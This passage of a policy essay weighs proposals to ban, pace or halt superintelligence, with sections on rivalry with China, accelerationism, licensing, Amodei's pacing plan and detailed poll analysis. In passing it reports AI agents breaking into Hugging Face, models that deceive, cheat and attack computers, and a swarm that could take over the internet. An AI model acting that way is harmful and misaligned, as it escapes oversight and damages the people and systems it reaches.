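However, many recent advances have come from general-purpose models. The Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, was not a specialised tool for that problem. Developers might be able to build narrow tools that work equally well, but this would take time and money, and a company would have less reason to invest if it could not sell the same model for other work.

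Some supporters want to set the limit before anyone reaches it. In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker repeated an example from Baroness Harding. In the 1980s, a British committee chaired by Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, well before anyone could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Many countries adopted the limit. Acting early is easier because no business yet depends on exceeding the limit.

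The 14-day rule for embryo research is a good precedent for acting early, but a weaker one for defining superintelligence, which is harder to measure than an embryo's age in days. AI companies have also invested heavily in reaching superintelligence, while embryologists in the 1980s gave up experiments they could not yet perform.

### Rivalry with China

The most common objection is that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause on advanced AI would begin immediately. If Chinese companies were six months behind and the pause lasted two years, they could take the lead before it ended.

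The strength of this objection depends largely on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the country that built one could control it, that country might gain an enormous military and economic advantage. Two rival governments would then each want to build it whatever the other did, and a treaty between them would hold only if each could catch the other cheating. If nobody could control it, winning the race would bring no advantage, and each government would be better off stopping even if the other continued.

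Governments do not know which of these situations they are in. A president who thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control might still race if he is certain that China will, because stopping alone would leave his country exposed to the same danger and to a stronger China. He would have much more reason to stop if both countries stopped together. Verification is therefore central to the dispute, and a unilateral ban is much harder to defend than a joint one. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is less than a ban but would require some of the same inspectors.

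Supporters of an immediate American pause can reply that somebody has to move first, as Nixon did with biological weapons, although Nixon gave up little by doing so. The United States does have leverage that he lacked, because it and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It could use export controls to slow China during a pause, as the sponsors propose, but China might be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that was restricting its supplies.

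The British government has made a related argument about defence. In January, Lloyd rejected calls for an international moratorium on superintelligence, saying that Britain must embrace AI to protect itself from the harms of more advanced forms, MLex reported. This is a reason to have strong AI for defence, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, but it supports building superintelligence only if weaker systems could not provide that defence.

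### Lost benefits and the power to enforce

A superintelligence that people could control might cure diseases that human researchers have not been able to, so each year of delay could mean more deaths. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year. If a controllable superintelligence would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to about 50 million more cancer deaths.

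The same method can also estimate the lives a delay might save. There are roughly 8.3 billion people, so 50 million deaths equal 0.6% of the world's population. If the ten-year delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths on average than it caused. The calculation leaves out future generations, other diseases and everything else that superintelligence might do. It also assumes that the delay makes superintelligence safer, which would happen only if researchers used the ten years well.

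A permanent ban is harder to justify on these grounds than a moratorium. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". But the bill's first definition depends only on how capable a system is, so it would also ban a superintelligence that people had learned to control. The 2025 statement would allow that system once the statement's two conditions were met. Supporters of the technology would need to win a new vote in Congress to repeal a permanent ban, whereas under the statement they would need to persuade scientists and the public.

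Other critics think that superintelligence is too distant to justify such a burdensome law. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happened this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Hardin, however, reports that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. The survey predates the mathematical results of that autumn, and its milestone is demanding, since it would be delayed if AI lagged in even one occupation. A long wait would weaken the case for an immediate pause, but it would leave more time to build the inspection system that any later halt would need.

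A government that enforces a ban by tracking every large computer, deciding who may train a model and monitoring researchers could use those powers against its critics. It might also build superintelligence itself while forbidding everyone else to. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by applying its prohibitions to the British state as well as to companies. Barnett and colleagues reply that governments would need even more invasive controls if they waited until dangerous systems were already in use. That is plausible if such systems are coming, but people who doubt that they are would have to accept surveillance now to avoid a danger they do not expect.

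## Positions from accelerationism to a halt

People disagree far more about banning superintelligence than about banning undressing apps, so this section sorts the general positions on AI by the bans their supporters accept.

| Position | What it would forbid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accelerationism | Crimes that people commit with AI, but no model | Marc Andreessen, a US technology investor |
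| Bans on purpose-built tools | Programs made for one harmful purpose | The British offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Releasing a frontier model without tests or official approval | A call by leaders from 20 countries |
| Pacing | Reaching a given level of capability too soon | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Halt | Building more capable general-purpose models until they are safe, or ever | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a US writer on AI risk |

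People do not always fit this order. Elon Musk called the British government "fascist" over its response to Grok's fake nudes, yet he welcomed a proposal to slow down the whole industry.

### Why accelerationists oppose limits

Accelerationists think that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that limits do more harm than good. Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, set out the case in two 2023 texts, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

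Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's founding notes treat the growth of intelligence as part of a physical tendency of matter to organise itself in ways that use more energy, and conclude that people should speed this process up. That inference is weak, because a physical tendency is not necessarily good. Tumours also grow by using energy. Andreessen's main arguments do not depend on this inference.

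His first argument is that slowing AI down "will cost lives", and the manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars halved that number, each month of delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths. The argument is strong for products like self-driving cars, which have a clear benefit and can fail only on a limited scale. It is weaker for a system that might cause a catastrophe, because skipping a safety test can also lead to deaths, and it gives no reason to allow an undressing app.

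Andreessen also argues that regulation protects large companies. He borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that two groups gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when legal shops closed. Andreessen thinks sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists of AI, and big companies that hope to profit from the rules are the bootleggers. Suppose a licence requires $10 million of testing. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, but a start-up with $5 million could not afford to enter the market. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The problem hardly arises with a ban on purpose-built abuse tools, because no large company wants to sell them.

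Many opponents of AI regulation add that code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A capability ban also targets what a system does. Neither case concerned model weights, which are further from ordinary speech than source code is because nobody can read them for their meaning.

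Andreessen also argues that China's government wants to use AI for authoritarian control of its population and will try to spread that model abroad. As in the debate on superintelligence, this argument counts mainly against limits that China does not share. It is irrelevant to bans on tools that give a country no power.

Finally, Andreessen thinks that enforcing a worldwide limit would require a government to monitor every computer, and that this oppression would destroy the society it was meant to protect. He considers the danger imaginary because AI is not alive and does not want anything. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused harm whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense. His worry about surveillance is more serious, and some supporters of a halt share it.

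### Whether accelerationists accept any bans

Andreessen, an accelerationist, accepts bans on particular uses of AI. He writes in his essay that creating a biological weapon is already a crime, and that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". He also acknowledges that nearly every society treats child pornography as off limits, so any service that generates content will have some restrictions.

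His firm has turned this view into advice for legislators. In 2025 it published a policy paper titled *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* and, that December, a roadmap for federal legislation that begins with punishing harmful uses and protecting children.

Andreessen's two 2023 texts and the founding notes of e/acc do not discuss models built only to design pathogens or programs built only to make abuse images. An accelerationist could accept a ban on such programs because they have no good use, or reject it because legislators might later extend it to other programs. Andreessen gives some support to the second response in his essay, where he warns that restrictions on even the worst content lead to demands for more restrictions.

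American officials who oppose most AI regulation have made an exception for children. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to leave state child safety laws alone. He had also signed the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who publish fake nudes but does not ban the programs that make them.

The saying is therefore true of bans on uses. There is much less evidence that accelerationists would accept banning a model, even one made for a single harmful purpose.

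### Bans that stop at purpose-built tools

The next position is to ban programs designed for harm, but not general-purpose models. Britain's offence of possessing a program for generating child abuse images is a clear example, because it does not require a regulator to decide how capable a model may become.

Laws like this are easier to find than people who support them but want no further bans. Yann LeCun, a French AI pioneer and critic of warnings about extinction, has long argued for regulating products rather than research. That principle would allow a ban on undressing apps but doesn't require one.

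The British government has targeted purpose-built tools and declined to support a ban on superintelligence, but it now wants more than bans on tools. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said of the AI executives who had asked the council for safeguards, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

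The bans in this position would not cover general-purpose models, so anyone who thinks such a model could help cause a catastrophe has a reason to go further. People who stop at this position usually doubt the danger or think other safeguards can deal with it.

### Testing and licensing

Some people would let companies build powerful models but require tests or official approval before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Licensing reverses the usual legal default, because a model is illegal until an official approves it. A testing requirement alone is milder, since it bans a model only if the law also prohibits releasing models that fail.

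Government leaders took up the idea of testing in a statement on 21 September 2026, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany and the presidents of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Nobody signed for the United States, China, Britain or France, although the statement remained open to other leaders.

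The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

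These are cautious requests. The leaders directed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make tests mandatory. They did not propose barring models that fail from the market. The possible new institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but might have no power to stop the model. The vagueness probably helped such different governments agree, and it leaves the hardest decisions to later negotiations.

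### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development across companies or countries without forbidding it. Employees of the leading AI companies supported the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released on 28 July. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

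The employees worried about AI systems that do AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI employees asked for governments to have the option of slowing AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement started with 1,134 signatories, and a later copy lists 1,386, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

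Even the signatories disagreed about how to proceed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

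His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
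3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verification.

The first step resembles banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Evaluators can find out whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence alone does not slow anything down. The second step would, and it requires competitors to cooperate.

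Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly.

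Even so, a pacing rule would temporarily forbid some models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Suppose evaluators score models by capability and companies agree to gain no more than 10 points every six months. A company with a 100-point model in January could build a 110-point model in July and a 120-point model the following January. The 120-point model would be forbidden in July and permitted six months later, so pacing of this kind is a series of short capability bans.

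### Who should set the pace

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Altman and Musk, agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his essay. One Google scientist noted in a comment on the employees' statement that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

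Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be safer if all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

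David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. In an interview with CBS News, he said the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

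Sacks is right that each company can slow down on its own. An agreement among them is harder, because US antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors hold back products. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promised to delay their next models by six months, customers could sue them for limiting competition. The companies could avoid that risk if the government ordered or approved the delay. Sacks suggests that they simply agree to slow down and stop requesting this kind of government help, but their agreement would be legally safest with it.

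Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it take the full risk into account. Liability can work well for smaller harms, and it spares officials from deciding which models are too dangerous. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. The EU applies strict liability alongside the AI Act's rules on what companies may sell.

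In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes the plan from the opposite side. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown designed by its chief executive could protect its lead. Both critics suspect self-interest, but Sacks concludes that the government should refuse to help the companies, while Karpf concludes that the companies should have less power over the rules.

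This suspicion is a good reason to let someone without a stake in the result choose the limits and the evaluators, though Amodei may still be right about the danger. Sacks even questioned the independence of METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator.

### Halting development

Supporters of a halt want development to stop without waiting for proof that the next model is dangerous. Companies could resume only once somebody shows that continuing is safe, which could take decades. Pacing, by contrast, would let them continue at an approved speed.

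Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that a moratorium on large new training runs should be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system care about people, and that humanity would not survive a first failure. Some people in the industry now make similar predictions. According to Martin, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim.

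Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. If that is true, an indefinite pause cannot work, and the most anyone can do is slow development somewhat. But people sometimes choose not to do what is possible. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. Advanced AI offers much more money and power than a cloned baby, so this example shows only that restraint is possible.

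The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, asked for a narrower limit in September. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, a response to the government leaders, its policy director Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to restrict AI that improves itself "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and opposed any law that would shield AI companies from lawsuits.

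None of these four calls for limits asks for a permanent ban.

| Call in 2026 | Main request | How long the limit would last |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | It sets no limit yet |
| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators and an agreed rate of progress | Long enough for safety work to keep up |
| Leaders' call, September | Testing, common standards and perhaps an international institution | Testing would continue, but models could still reach the market |
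| Future of Life Institute's reply, September | Restrictions on AI that improves itself | Until research makes it safe |

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and Stop AI, a US protest group, also wants a permanent ban on it. Most of the prominent people who called for limits in 2026 asked for something much weaker, so their calls are not evidence of support for a permanent ban.

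### What Washington and Beijing accept

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would refuse any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology instead. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", ABC News reported.

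His administration has intervened more than these speeches suggest. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two named models, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. It seems to object mainly to rules that would bind American companies in advance or give other countries a say.

China's government speaks more favourably of limits. Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" when he visited the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though the rules focus heavily on content, including political content.

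However, China has not proposed to stop building frontier models. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting open models is hard to combine with pacing, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. It also serves China's interests, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

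China and the US agreed at the Washington summit to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump still intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not restrict which AI systems anyone builds.

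The US elections in November strengthened the supporters of AI legislation in Congress but did not change Trump's position. On 16 November his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later he met Xi again in Shenzhen. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulations that would "control and suppress SI".

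Trump uses "SI" to mean super intelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general. This could confuse the debate about a ban, because opponents of all AI regulation and opponents of a ban on superintelligence could now use the same sentence to state their views. A person could easily oppose the ban without opposing all regulation.

The clearest agreement from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent describes it, the agreement covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it limits only how armies use AI. An army could comply by having one officer approve an operation in which thousands of drones then choose their own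 targets.

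## What surveys show about public support

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and large majorities want rules for it. But support for a ban depends heavily on how the question is asked. Pollsters can ask whether people agree with a statement, whether they support a single proposal, or which of two policies they prefer (a forced-choice question). In a forced-choice question, support for a ban can change completely depending on the alternative.

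### The same ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. Voters preferred a ban by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, with users alone responsible for any illegal activity. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, voters preferred the standards by 66% to 21%.

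Both questions described the same temporary ban, so the results don't show that voters accepted a temporary ban but rejected a permanent one. Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. The questions differed only in their last few words, which referred to "these systems" in one and "these more powerful models" in the other. The AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls this an "outright ban", which may confuse readers, although it also says the ban was temporary.

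The order of the options also differed, with the ban listed second when the alternative was no regulation and first when it was standards. People who answer on a screen tend to favour the first option slightly, so the order probably narrowed the gap between the two results, if it had any effect.

By a rough reconstruction, the ban was a second choice for most of its supporters. Out of 100 voters, 21 preferred the ban to standards. In a third question, 8 preferred no regulation to standards, while 78 preferred standards. If these 21 and 8 people kept to their choices when standards were not on offer, then 42 of the other 71 chose the ban, 9 chose no regulation, and about 20 were unsure.

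The institute concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than they were calling for a ban. That seems right, but if Congress fails to pass mandatory standards, many of those 42 people might still prefer a ban to no rules.

The comparison with standards also has a weakness, because the question described standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed this description had little reason to want a ban, but supporters of a halt doubt that developers know how to meet such standards. The institute says its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but none of these three questions mentioned drawbacks of a ban such as lost medical research or competition with China.

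When voters only had to agree or disagree, an even larger majority agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

| Question in the June 2026 poll | For the limit | For the other answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control: agree or disagree? | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% | 19% |
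| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards? | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner could quote the top row and an AI company the bottom row, and both would be quoting the same voters accurately. The statement in the top row also differs in substance, because it doesn't mention making anything illegal and it sets a higher threshold, since a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans.

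Republicans and Democrats responded to the alternatives in similar ways. Support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The institute calls partisan differences negligible and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, but its own figures show a 17-point gap on the choice between a ban and no regulation.

Most voters supported each proposed rule that stopped short of a ban. They preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They supported mandatory safety tests before release by 71% to 13%, even though they were told that these could slow innovation. Support for shared international standards was lower, at 55% to 26%, in a question that mentioned the possibility of China developing AI without restrictions.

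### The data centre questions

The institute found a similar pattern when it asked about data centres. When the choice was between keeping new data centres out of their community and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to keep them out and 21% would allow them. When the option to allow them came with AI rules, those figures were 38% and 47%. The regulated option also promised job protections, such as retraining for workers, so safety rules may not explain the whole change.

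The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates these results. It says that the regulated data centre had majority support and that more than 70% of each party would accept one. The 70% figures came from a question that offered only regulated or unregulated data centres, so people who wanted neither could not say so. When voters could refuse a data centre, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats accepted the regulated one, and another 44% of Democrats rejected it.

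The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews with mostly the same US adults, who were not offered a competing policy. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, when 1,320 people took part. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on which models should be legal, although Common Dreams' report on the Sanders and Casar bill treats hostility to data centres and support for the bill as parts of the same public mood.

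### The claim that 95% of Americans reject a race

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the results and the definitions shown to respondents. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

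In the main result, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. That figure combines the 30% who said never with the roughly 34% who would accept it once safety and control were confirmed. Fortune (2025) reported that all 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety, which understates how many people rejected the technology altogether.

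The institute's president, Max Tegmark, drew a bolder conclusion in a statement that Fortune quoted: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible," even though people in the other 95% held very different views from one another.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
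| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is controllable and safe | About 34% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollster's classification | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these groups | About 4% |

Tegmark's claim is defensible if "race" means developing superintelligence as fast as possible, but it is misleading as evidence for a ban because his 95% includes people who would let companies develop it as they develop other products. By the same method, an AI company could say that 70% of Americans reject a permanent ban. The 64% figure best supports the institute's 2025 statement, because that statement also called for prohibiting superintelligence until it was safe.

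The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also says that only 5% support the status quo, which it describes as fast, unregulated development. Some respondents may have thought that "normal business processes" described the status quo better, in which case support for the status quo was closer to 16%.

### Other polls on superintelligence

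Data for Progress, a progressive group, polled more than 1,300 likely US voters on the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026 and found 68% in favour. According to Common Dreams, 25% were opposed, and the bill had the support of 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. Only 30% of adults in the 2025 poll wanted superhuman AI never to exist, so some of the bill's supporters probably liked the pause more than the permanent ban.

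Later that month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. The 58% figure does not measure support for a ban, because a person can oppose a company's plan without wanting to make it illegal.

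In Britain, as in the United States, a safety requirement appears to be more popular than a ban. In January 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, which later drafted the British bill on superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 60% would outlaw the development of AI models smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

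Public support for preventing superintelligence predates the AI advances of 2026. In a 2023 US survey for the AI Policy Institute, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

### Slowing down or stopping

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have found strong support for slowing AI development but much less for stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave US adults four options for what AI companies should do. It found that 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Even that stop is fairly mild, because a company can have a system's safety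 evaluated long before anyone proves the system safe.

Supporters of limits can add the 47% who chose slower development to the 30% who chose to stop it and report that 77% want at least a slowdown, while opponents of a ban can point out that 70% did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, an article on a poll from the same month, likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

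Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 86% supported the idea while 9% opposed it. Although 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). This greater concern about human misuse fits bans on harmful uses better than a ban on superintelligence.

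AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said at about the right pace. The share saying "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

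The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had reported almost the same share, 63%, in February, with 16% not sure. In 2023, 49% thought AI development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The surveys differ in method, so they give only a rough idea of how much opinion has changed.

Most people still favored caution when asked to choose between it and competition. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, about 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). However, "careful" is an appealing word, and respondents did not have to say which models they would ban.

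### Weapons, deepfakes, faces and children

Autonomous weapons are the only case here with comparable answers from many countries. Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about them in a survey commissioned by campaigners for a ban and published in early 2021. The question explained that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the time. On average, 61% opposed their use in war and 21% supported it. India was the clearest exception, with more supporters than opponents.

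The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 US adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The programme usually has people read arguments for and against a proposal before they answer, which makes the result more reliable than an immediate reaction to the phrase "killer robots". But the US government has opposed binding rules under presidents of both parties, so public opinion has had little visible effect.

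Another Quinnipiac result suggests why the argument that machines make fewer mistakes may not persuade people. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), released in March, found that most Americans would want a human to help read their medical scans even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. People who want a doctor involved even when the AI is more accurate may also want a soldier involved in a decision to kill.

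Large majorities of voters in both parties support banning political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of politicians. In a 2024 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, more than four in five Republican and Democratic voters supported a use ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

Facial recognition divides people more. When Pew asked US adults in late 2021 about widespread police use of the technology, 46% called it a good idea for society and 27% a bad one. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) also found that most Americans supported a role for AI in identifying suspects. A ban on all police use might therefore be unpopular in the United States. Neither poll covered scanning everyone in a public place to find one person, the practice that the EU restricts.

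The available figures on children measure priorities and fears. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a US research group that promotes marriage and family life, found that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put child safety before the growth of the technology industry, according to Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 61% expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 11% expected it to help. Someone who wants Congress to put child safety first and expects AI to harm it could still prefer parental controls to a ban on companion chatbots, especially after learning that a ban would require adults to prove their age.

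A survey question about nudifiers could mislead in the same way. Nearly everyone would probably support banning them, but respondents would face a harder choice if asked whether to block a general chatbot such as Grok until its owner can prevent fake nudes.

| Subject | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | 21% or 63% of likely US voters | Support for a temporary ban, depending on the alternative |
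| Superhuman AI | 30% of US adults | Belief that nobody should ever develop it |
| Smarter-than-human AI | 60% of British adults | Support for outlawing its development |
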